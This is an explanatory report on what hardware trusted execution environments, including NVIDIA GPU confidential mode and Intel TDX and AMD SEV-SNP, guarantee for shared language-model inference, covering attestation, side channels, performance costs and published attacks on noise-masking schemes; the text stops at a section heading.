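# What hardware trusted execution environments can and cannot guarantee for shared AI inference

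## What is a trusted execution environment, and how does shared AI inference run inside one?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's own operator should be unable to read or change. Chip designers developed the first TEEs in the early 2000s to protect small secrets, such as cryptographic keys, inside a processor. AI companies now run whole language models inside them. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among those deploying such services at production scale. These services are meant to let people send prompts to a model on another company's hardware without trusting that company's staff or system software. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. It is usually shared, meaning that many people's prompts pass through the same hardware and often through the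 same running copy of the model.

### Why encryption leaves a prompt readable

Security engineers distinguish data in transit across a network, data at rest on a disk, and data in use by a processor. Encryption protects the first two well but does little for data in use, because a language model converts a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, points out that these operations need direct access to the values. An ordinary server therefore decrypts each prompt on arrival and keeps it unencrypted in memory for as long as the model needs it. Whoever controls the operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones), can copy that memory without breaking the encryption, because that software manages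 the machine's memory.

Cryptographers have ways to compute on data while keeping it hidden. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several machines so that none of them holds the whole input. Both are slow. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, and *RealmEye* (2026) cites BumbleBee, a multi-party system for language models that runs large ones several hundred times slower than plain execution.

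A TEE gives a weaker kind of guarantee but recovers most of the speed. The processor computes on unencrypted values, and the hardware blocks everyone else from accessing them. Estimates of the remaining slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports throughput losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, while *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 35–63% with a small model on the newer H200, with the largest losses at small batch sizes. Even a 63% loss is far smaller than a slowdown of several hundred times.

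### What the boundary encloses

The usual definition of a TEE comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. It requires some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE, and cannot add, remove or alter either that data or the code. Unauthorised parties include the machine's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access. The definition requires only a level of assurance because, according to the Consortium, absolute security does not exist. The stated goal is to make an attack by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable".

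Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and gave it little memory, so they were poorly suited to large models and the complex software around them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer defined in software with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM). Inside it, an operator can run an unmodified operating system, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, and a model server such as vLLM or SGLang, which receives prompts, runs the model and returns the answer in pieces. Because large models need a GPU to run at a useful speed, NVIDIA added a GPU confidential mode, which extends the confidential VM's protection to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports experiments that ran versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters entirely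 inside Intel's processor TEEs, so a GPU is not strictly necessary.

The host is everything on the operator's side of the machine outside the TEE, including the hypervisor, the administrators and the programs that imitate disks and network cards for the virtual machine. Even when the host cannot read the prompt, it still starts the confidential VM, supplies its memory and processor time, carries its network traffic, and can shut it down.

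The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a language model, it is large. It includes the processor and GPU with their built-in software, the operating system inside the confidential VM, the GPU driver and usually the entire model server. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in vLLM, and 2.4 million lines and 18 such vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

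People can also belong to the trusted computing base, sometimes by accident. Many clouds manage their workloads with a system called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues show that a Kubernetes administrator can use one standard command to open a command line inside a confidential VM as its most privileged user. The administrator can then read the data even though the memory protection is intact. A research prototype from Stanford had a related weakness. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré aimed to avoid trusting the cloud provider, but they ran their tests on Microsoft's Azure, which supplied closed-source code for the virtual machine. They acknowledge that their demonstration therefore still required trust in Azure.

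A remote user cannot see any of this directly, so they rely on attestation, a statement signed with a hardware key identifying which code and configuration were loaded. In a typical exchange, the user's software sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number together with its measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded code and configuration. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the measurements with values it already accepts. The random number shows that the response is not a replay of an old one.

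Even with all of this in place, information can escape through a side channel, an indirect signal such as timing or memory-access pattern that reveals protected data. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that processes a secret number bit by bit, performing a doubling for every 0 and a doubling plus an addition for every 1. An attacker who measures the chip's power use can tell which operations ran and work out the secret without accessing the memory that holds it. Timing alone reveals less, roughly the share of 1s. In this simple case, the programmer can add a dummy addition for every 0 so that both kinds of bit look alike. According to the Consortium, TEE confidentiality depends on the assumption that there are no exploitable side channels, and hardware vendors and application developers are jointly responsible for meeting it. Many system designers, including Schambach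 and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, exclude side channels from the attacks they set out to stop.

### One prompt, from arrival to reply

A request changes form several times on its way through the service, and it crosses from the CPU to the GPU and back.

| Step | Runs on | Readable there, inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the request | CPU | Prompt text |
| Tokenizing | CPU | Prompt text and token numbers |
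| Scheduling and cache lookup | CPU | Token numbers |
| Prefill | GPU | Token numbers, intermediate results, KV cache |
| Decode | GPU | Newest token, KV cache of the conversation so far |
| Sampling | GPU | Scores for possible next tokens |
| Detokenizing and encrypting the reply | CPU | Answer text |

The user's computer first sets up an encrypted connection to the TEE. In a prototype by Biderman and colleagues, the user's computer and the CPU side of the TEE generate fresh keys and derive a shared secret from them, and the user's computer checks attestations from both the processor and the GPU. This adds two to six seconds at the start of a chat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another arrangement, in which the provider decrypts prompts outside the TEE and passes them in as plain text. The provider has then already seen the prompt, so the TEE can at best protect the model's weights.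 To protect the user's privacy, prompts must be decrypted only inside the TEE.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which breaks a word into characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a table. Tokenization stays on the CPU because each merge depends on the one before it, whereas a GPU is fast only when it can do many similar things at once. When Lee and colleagues moved the tokenizer to the GPU, it ran about 632 times slower.

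*Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walkthrough of the server's August 2025 code, describes what happens next. The request joins a queue, and at every step a scheduler on the CPU picks the requests to work on. The server then copies their token numbers and some bookkeeping data to the GPU. This data must leave the confidential VM's private memory and pass through a shared region that the host can access, so the sender encrypts it first.

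The GPU's first pass covers the whole prompt and bears the name prefill. In each layer of the model, every token produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens will need to consult. The server stores them in the KV cache so that it need not compute them again. They take up a lot of room. vLLM keeps them in blocks of 16 tokens, and for a layer with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, one block needs

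2 × 16 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

With 32 such layers, an 8,000-token conversation fills about a gigabyte of GPU memory, all of it derived from what the user and the model wrote.

Decode follows prefill and produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode pass processes only the newest token and uses the KV cache for all earlier ones. The GPU must still read all the model's weights from memory on every pass, so when it serves a single user, it spends most of its time fetching weights. With continuous batching, the server lays the tokens of many users' requests end to end and runs them through the model in one pass, so they share each read of the weights. Requests can join or leave the batch at every step. Position numbers and masks ensure that each request draws only on its own tokens.

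Prefix caching lets a server reuse the KV cache for the beginning of an earlier prompt when a new prompt starts with the same tokens, such as the same long set of instructions. To find a match, vLLM hashes each full block's tokens together with the previous block's hash, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. The hash does not depend on who sent the request unless the operator adds something to distinguish senders. Prefix caching was on by default in the version Gordic describes. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains that the server starts replying sooner when the beginning of a request is already cached.

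Each pass through the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the server uses these scores to sample one token. It then converts the token to text on the CPU, encrypts it and sends it. Chat services commonly send each piece of text as soon as it is ready, so the reply leaves the TEE as a series of small encrypted messages.

### Two meanings of "multi-tenant"

A tenant is a customer or user who shares hardware or a model server with others. In the older cloud sense, tenants are customers who each rent a virtual machine on the same physical computer. If these are confidential VMs, the hardware separates them from one another and from the host. TDX and SEV-SNP were designed for this situation.

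Shared inference usually means that many users, sometimes hundreds, send prompts to one model server inside one confidential VM. The TEE's boundary surrounds the whole VM, so all of these users' data is on the same side of it. *RealmEye* notes that Arm's version of the technology shields the VM only from the outside. Inside the VM, one program handles everyone's prompts and keeps their KV caches in the same GPU memory. The server software separates users by recording which cache block belongs to which request and by applying masks in the forward pass.

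Ordinary bugs can defeat that kind of separation. In 2023 OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the chat titles and histories of others. Shi and colleagues cite the incident as a motive for their work. A service can protect users against a compromised model server, a malicious host, or both. The first of their two designs assumes an honest host and a model server that an attacker has taken over, and it uses no TEE. The second builds on the first and adds a TEE because it treats the host as an adversary too.

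Giving every user a separate confidential VM with its own model would restore the hardware boundary between users, but each VM would need a full copy of the weights in GPU memory, and the service would lose the savings from batching users' requests together. Few services could afford this for a large model. It also isn't always clear what should get its own VM, since teams, end users or even single sessions within one paying account may need to be isolated from each other.

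### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often describe language models as probabilistic because the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the causes of this variation, two of which matter here.

One is deliberate. The model's scores become probabilities, and the server draws the next token at random according to them. With scores *z* and a setting called temperature, *T*, token *i* has probability

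p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1, the first would come up 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which yields the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Given identical scores and an identical generator state, then, sampling always picks the same token.

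The other cause is unintended numerical nondeterminism. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits the long sums inside a model into parts that it adds in parallel, and the split depends on the size and shape of the batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, a request's sums can therefore be added in a different order when it is batched with different requests. Much of the variation that looks random to a user thus comes from other users' traffic. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces variation between runs with the same input and the same batch to operations that are uncommon in modern inference, so this kind is less of a concern.

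Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Vosti*. They ran the same prompts in vLLM's default mode, both alone and in batches of various sizes and orders, then compared the complete sets of scores bit by bit. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 177 of 296 pairs matched. When they compared a fresh computation with one that reused a cached prefix, 3 of 14 matched.

Most of these differences are too small to change a token. But if two candidate tokens are nearly tied, or the random draw lands very close to the boundary between them, a change in the last bits can change which token is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. A fixed seed removes the deliberate randomness but not these differences, so users who fix both the seed and the sampling settings can still receive different answers, as *CoRun* (2026) notes.

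### Who might attack

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who fully controls everything outside the TEE. In practice, that control takes several forms, which give the attacker different powers.

The strongest attacker using only software is someone who controls the host, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. This attacker decides when the confidential VM runs and which physical memory it occupies, and can observe much of what the VM does even where they cannot read its data.

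Another tenant has far less control. A tenant in a separate VM shares only the physical machine with the victim. A user of the same model server needs no access to the machine and can send ordinary requests and time the replies.

A network observer can see when encrypted messages pass between the user and the service and, without padding, how long they are, but not what they contain. An active attacker on the network can also drop, replay or alter messages. Schambach and colleagues include such an attacker in their design.

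A person with physical access, such as a data-centre technician, can attach equipment to the server. The Consortium expects a TEE to withstand simpler physical attacks, including reading memory chips after cooling them, monitoring the wires between components and plugging a hostile device into a port. The Consortium excludes long or invasive attacks on the chip itself, such as scraping away its layers or probing it with an electron microscope.

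One company can fill several of these roles. A cloud provider runs the host, carries part of the network traffic and employs the technicians. The company that writes the model server differs because its code runs inside the boundary, where the hardware protects it along with the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect that code and confirm that the running program matches it. A host can still switch the machine off at any time, and the Consortium says current TEEs do not address attacks on availability.

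## What do the processor and the GPU protect, and by what means?

NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode works only with a confidential VM, so weaknesses in the processor that runs the VM also weaken the GPU's protection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that an attacker who breaks into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection, because the VM holds all the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full rights to configure the GPU.

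### How the processor isolates a virtual machine

When a confidential VM starts, the processor creates an encryption key that lasts only as long as the VM does. A circuit in the memory controller, on the processor chip, encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it. A hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext at best. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which helps an attacker with physical access.

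Encryption alone would not stop the host from tampering with a VM's memory. A VM uses its own page addresses, and a table translates them into locations in physical memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls that table. It could save the ciphertext of a page, wait for the VM to update the page, and then put the old ciphertext back. The VM would decrypt it without error and continue with stale data, such as a list of blocked users that lacks the latest entry. The hypervisor could also make two of the VM's addresses point to the same physical page. Plain SEV prevents neither attack, which is why *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends AMD processors with the later SEV-SNP.

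Intel and AMD close the gap differently. Intel places a piece of signed software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the VM. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter, and only the module can edit the translation tables for a VM's private pages. The hypervisor has to go through the module to add or remove a page, and if a page is added while the VM is running, the VM has to accept it before using it. AMD leaves the translation table with the hypervisor but adds a second table, which records the owner of every physical page and the address at which the page should appear to that owner. The processor checks each translation against this record and raises a fault if they don't match. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the VM's earlier approval of it lapses. Firmware on a separate security processor inside the AMD chip manages the keys and launches the VMs.

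Intel's module and AMD's firmware are both part of the trusted computing base, and both have had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX, including attacks in which the host sends malicious interrupts to the VM. Operators have to install firmware and microcode updates to stay protected.

Even when these protections work, the host still schedules the VM, chooses its physical pages and delivers its interrupts, which lets it observe some of the VM's page and cache activity. The host also handles all input and output. Disks and network cards normally read and write memory directly, but the hardware keeps them out of a confidential VM's private pages. The VM therefore exchanges data with devices through unprotected pages, and its software has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there. Standard encryption software does this for network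 traffic and disks. A GPU is harder to accommodate because it also has to compute on the data.

### How a GPU joins the confidential VM

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential mode but few specifications, and most of the relevant software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together how the mode works using a server with eight H100 GPUs and two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP. Their setup could pass only one GPU to a confidential VM, so they tested one. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

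During the GPU's signed boot, small controllers on the chip start in a fixed order and check one another's firmware. Boot code in the GPU's read-only memory checks the first controller's firmware, which a separate security chip has already checked on boards that have one. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The host can alter the memory that holds this firmware, but the GPU will not run it without a valid NVIDIA signature.

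Next, the driver and the GPU agree on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret even if others can read their messages. A host between them could try to run one exchange with each side, so the driver also needs proof that it is talking to a genuine GPU. The GPU proves this with a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip at the factory. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the System Processor, and six more protect commands to a security controller called SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the driver.

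Most of the GPU's memory then becomes a compute protected region. The host cannot read this region over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, and the copy engines encrypt data that leaves it for unprotected memory. Once a compute engine has used the region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing any memory outside it, so a program on the GPU cannot write a plaintext prompt where the host could read it. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

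Inside the region, everything is plaintext while the GPU computes, including the weights and every user's KV cache. NVIDIA relies on the H100's packaging to protect this data. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, with a good chance of destroying the GPU. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) mentions this reliance on packaging as a reason some consider the GPU's protection weaker than that of a CPU, which encrypts its memory. The newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the package. It encrypts traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), but its cores still work on plaintext.

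Confidential mode also has to restrict administrators' normal access to the GPU. On an ordinary server, they can read and change a GPU's control registers through a range of addresses, which spans 16 megabytes on the H100. Acting as a hostile host, Gu and colleagues read the entire range four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% an error. The remaining 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why the host needs them. They tested only reading, so their results don't show what a host might achieve by writing.

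Servers also have a small management computer that works even when the main system is down, and technicians can use it to inspect the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode limits this access to basic health information and disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters. Developers who need the counters can start the GPU in a special mode that keeps the encryption on, but the GPU then fails attestation.

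### Encrypted transfers and replayed messages

The VM and the GPU exchange data through shared memory called a "bounce buffer". The driver places encrypted data there, and a copy engine fetches it, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse path.

The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It combines the key with a 96-bit number, the initialization vector or IV, to produce a stream of pseudo-random bits, and then combines that stream with the message bit by bit using exclusive-or (⊕). The IV must never repeat under the same key. If it does, two messages P₁ and P₂ meet the same stream, which cancels out when an eavesdropper combines the ciphertexts:

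C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The eavesdropper then knows where the two messages differ, even without the key. To prevent this, the sender increments the IV after every message.

AES-GCM also computes an authentication tag over each message. The receiver recomputes the tag, and if the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails. The counter extends this check to replayed messages. If the host resends a recorded copy of message 41 just after the GPU has accepted the original, the GPU checks the tag using its own count, now 42, rather than an IV taken from the message. The tag does not match, so the GPU rejects the copy. The same check catches a dropped message, because the next one was encrypted with a later count than the GPU's.

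Counters eventually run out, and long use of one key also weakens it in other ways. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the software did not yet support key replacement for Blackwell GPUs, or for Hopper servers that assign eight GPUs to one VM. In the eight-GPU mode, an application crashes when its counter runs out, and the only way to get new keys is to shut down the confidential VM and start another. A counter that used all 96 bits of the IV would practically never run out, so some of those bits presumably serve another purpose. Gu and colleagues found that several channels share one copy engine's keys while each keeps its own count, which would be unsafe unless part of the IV distinguished the channels.

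### What the host could still see on an H100

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. To test this, Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travels between the confidential VM and the GPU, and found something exposed on five of them. They could not judge the sixth because NVIDIA's software is closed.

| Path | Protection observed | What the host can see or change |
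|---|---|---|
| Control messages to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Headers and queue positions, which it can also change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Automatic movement of pages between CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted; signed setup commands | Queue positions and completion signals of the setup channel |
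| Wiping of freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands, and completion signals that it can also change |
| CUDA programs, with their data and weights | Unknown: closed source | Unknown |

The control messages are one source of such a leak. The driver encrypts the content of each message but leaves its header readable, along with a table listing where in memory the messages are. The host can find this table among many gigabytes because the table's first entry is its own address, so the host can check the start of every memory page for that page's address. It can then follow which messages are active, and when a message fills more than one slot, the host can identify the type of command from the message's length with high accuracy. The host can also alter the queue positions. Gu and colleagues argue that this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, though they do not report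 having done this.

To study the timing signal, the researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers through the System Processor during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was fixed overhead for each request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones but could not determine their exact size. The researchers suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

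In principle, a host could make the driver treat a memory wipe as complete before it was by forging a "finished" signal from SEC2. These signals are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it.

These findings reveal when the GPU is active and roughly what kind of work it is managing, and some give the host limited room to interfere, but none exposes the text of a prompt. The most important gap for AI inference is in the sixth path, which carries prompts and weights. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's closed CUDA software fetch the expected encryption keys but could not follow what it did with them. They describe how the path should work but label the description as speculation. The guarantee for the data users care about most therefore depends largely on NVIDIA's own claims. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA's security staff. The tests used driver versions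 550 and 570, and later versions may behave differently.

### Whole GPUs, linked GPUs and parts of a GPU

In the modes that NVIDIA documents, each GPU belongs entirely to one VM. Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, a confidential VM can receive all eight GPUs of a server together with the four switches that connect them. Data travels between those GPUs unencrypted, so anyone able to tap the links or the switches could read or alter it. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left out encryption for performance reasons.

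Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, but the feature arrived some time after the chips did. In August 2025, NVIDIA still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, according to its release notes. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user later confirmed that servers with eight B200 GPUs were running with encrypted links under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list multi-GPU support for the B200 and the newer B300. A confidential VM that uses more than one GPU must take every GPU in the server.

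A single GPU could in theory be divided among several customers' confidential VMs instead. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. NVIDIA's product page for MIG advertises instances isolated with confidential computing, but its *Reference Implementations* guide lists MIG as unsupported in confidential mode. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, another forum thread, a user reports that MIG stopped working after they turned on confidential mode, and a reply confirms that the two do not work together. The technical documentation and the user's experience agree, so they deserve more weight than the advertisement. A customer who wants hardware isolation therefore has to rent at least one whole GPU, and anyone with too little traffic to fill one has to share a model server.

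Newer hardware mostly makes the protected area larger. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack, as one security domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. A domain of that size can hold a very large model, but it does not by itself separate the users whose prompts the model processes.

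Another change, based on the TDISP and IDE standards, would remove the bounce buffer. The VM would first verify the GPU and then let it read private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypted the PCIe link. Software would have less to encrypt and so fewer chances to leave data unencrypted by mistake. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026.

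### What the vendor promises and excludes

NVIDIA says it aims to keep the host from reading or altering code and data, and to withstand basic physical attacks such as using a device to eavesdrop on the PCIe connection. The table compares these goals with the exclusions in NVIDIA's documents and the gaps that Gu and colleagues found.

| Property | Main protection | Declared exclusion | Gap found on the H100 |
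|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Per-VM memory keys, protected GPU region, AES-GCM | Sophisticated physical attacks; plaintext NVLink on Hopper | Readable control metadata; timing of transfers |
| Integrity | Page-ownership checks, signed firmware, authentication tags | Sophisticated physical attacks | Changeable queue positions and completion signals |
| Replay protection | Control of page mappings, message counters | None specific to replay | Possible repetition of control messages |
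| Availability | None against the host | Denial of service | Not tested |

Although availability is generally excluded, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the design should stop one customer from disabling another customer's GPU or crashing the server. Even if the hypervisor cuts off a VM's network or power, the data should stay secret, because the hypervisor cannot read the keys and the hardware destroys them when the VM ends or the GPU resets.

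Timing and memory-access patterns, which are side channels, appear on neither NVIDIA's list of threats in scope nor its list of exclusions. The first list covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, rollback, replay and attacks on the cryptography. The second covers denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. A buyer cannot tell from these lists whether NVIDIA would treat the timing signal on the H100 as a failure of the protection it promises.

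### Why measurements of the cost disagree

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal speed in confidential mode. In NVIDIA's tests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% on B300 GPUs running a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters and handling between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that an H100 handled 45–70% more requests with confidential mode off, so switching it on reduced throughput by about 31–41%.

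The two tests measured different kinds of work. NVIDIA loaded one model and kept it on the GPUs. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues sent requests for three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to a GPU that held one at a time, so the server had to keep swapping them. Each swap sent an entire model through the bounce buffer, and the researchers attribute most of the loss to encrypting and decrypting it. By comparison, a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up 32 kilobytes at four bytes per token number, while the Llama model in their test takes up 16 gigabytes, about half a million times as much.

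Users would notice the delay mainly when deadlines are tight. With a limit of 40 seconds, the server answered 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it. With 80 seconds, both figures were above 90%. An operator can avoid much of this delay by dedicating each GPU to one model. By the same reasoning, moving large KV caches out to ordinary memory and back would probably also take longer in confidential mode.

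A second cost arises even when the model stays put. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds a small delay, and NVIDIA says this is often the larger factor in inference. If a step of the model normally takes time T and the mode adds a fixed delay t, the share of throughput lost is

t / (T + t).

A hypothetical delay of half a millisecond per step would reduce throughput by 20% when a step takes 2 milliseconds, but by only 2.4% when it takes 20. Small models and small batches have short steps, so they should lose the most throughput. This fits the large losses that Schambach and colleagues measured with a small model. NVIDIA's own results fit less well, because with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss rose from 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128.

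Performance also depends on software. NVIDIA ran its tests with recent changes to the model server SGLang that bundle many small pieces of GPU work together and stop the scheduler from waiting while tokens are copied back. Servers without such changes may do worse. NVIDIA also lists the time until the first token among its measurements but publishes no figures for it, so its results cover steady output better than the wait before an answer begins. Some functions are unavailable, including GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards exchange data with a GPU without going through the CPU's memory. The August 2025 release notes list it as unsupported, which could hamper models spread over several servers.

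### Designs that keep the GPU outside

Some researchers leave the GPU outside the TEE and hide the data from it. This avoids the need for a costly GPU with a confidential mode, and it removes NVIDIA's closed software from the trusted computing base. The method depends on a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose that the TEE wants to multiply a secret vector x by a weight matrix W. It adds a random mask r and sends x + r to the GPU, which returns (x + r)W. Since

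(x + r)W = xW + rW,

the TEE can subtract rW and keep the answer. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, introduced this approach for earlier neural networks.

But calculating rW takes as much work as calculating xW, which is the job the TEE is meant to hand over. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model with an Intel SGX processor. With a fresh mask each time, the first token took 187 seconds to appear. To reduce this delay, many designs prepare a small set of noise vectors n₁ to n_K in advance, often about ten, and store the product of each with W. Each new mask r is then a random mixture of the stored vectors, and the TEE obtains rW by mixing the stored products in the same proportions. This cut the wait in their test to 3.61 seconds.

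Making the masks from ten stored vectors also ruined the protection. If there were only one stored vector, every mask would be a multiple of it, and an attacker who learned its direction could remove the mask from any message. With ten, the masks can vary in ten directions, but a vector inside this LLaMA model can have 14,336 dimensions, so almost all of it stays unmasked.

Saini and colleagues used this to attack designs like TransLinkGuard, which protects a company's model on a device that the user controls. The company shuffles the weights before delivering them, and only the TEE knows the order. The attacker controls the GPU, so they can choose what the TEE masks next. When they submit a vector of zeros, they get back only noise, and doing this 11 or 12 times lets them work out all ten directions. A simple calculation then removes those directions from any later message. Next, the attacker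 submits vectors with a single 1 in them, one for each position. The place where each 1 ends up reveals the secret order. Recovering the secrets of one layer of the LLaMA-3 model took about six minutes, and the attack also worked at the scale of a model with 405 billion parameters.

A related attack defeats integrity checks in the systems Soter and TSQP. The TEE in these systems mixes test inputs, whose answers it already knows, into the real work to catch a GPU that returns false results. It builds these tests from ten stored vectors. The attacker records two separate batches of traffic and looks for the directions common to both, which come from the tests because the real data differs between batches. The attacker can then answer every test correctly and return false results for everything else.

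Saini and colleagues ran both attacks on simulations of the protocols and assumed that the TEE was perfect. The flaw is in the protocols' mathematics, so better hardware would not fix it. They add that mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time does not help. They mainly attacked the secrecy of a company's weights, but the same algebra would apply to a service that hid users' prompts behind reused noise. The attacks do not break masks that the TEE uses only once. A system can prepare single-use masks during quiet periods, but each mask still requires a full multiplication.

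Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that without masks, an attacker who saw the data sent to the GPU could reconstruct prompts with about 80% accuracy. Their SpliTEE system masks the data with noise calibrated by differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much anyone can learn about an input from a noisy version of it. The TEE later subtracts the noise's effect. Slalom loses accuracy because it has to round the model's numbers to whole numbers, which SpliTEE doesn't do. But SpliTEE's designers have to limit the noise, because subtracting very large numbers leaves rounding errors. With models of three and four billion parameters, their attack on the masked data did little better than guessing common words.

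SpliTEE assumes that the GPU may expose data but computes correctly, so it does not protect against an operator who alters the results. It ran models nearly twice as fast as a TDX virtual machine without a GPU. This gain is modest compared with that of GPU confidential mode, which runs the whole model on the GPU and lost at most 7.5% of its throughput in NVIDIA's tests. Masking is therefore most useful to operators who only have GPUs without a confidential mode, or who do not want to trust NVIDIA's closed design.

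## What does an attestation prove about the service that answers?

The protections in the processor and the GPU help remote users only if they can tell that the protections are on. Attestation provides evidence of this, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes it as one of the two key elements of confidential computing, along with the TEE itself. But attestation supports only the narrow claim that a genuine chip loaded particular code in a particular configuration. Users may wrongly take it as proof of much more, for example that the service keeps no data or that the machine is in their own country.

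### From a key in the chip to an encrypted session

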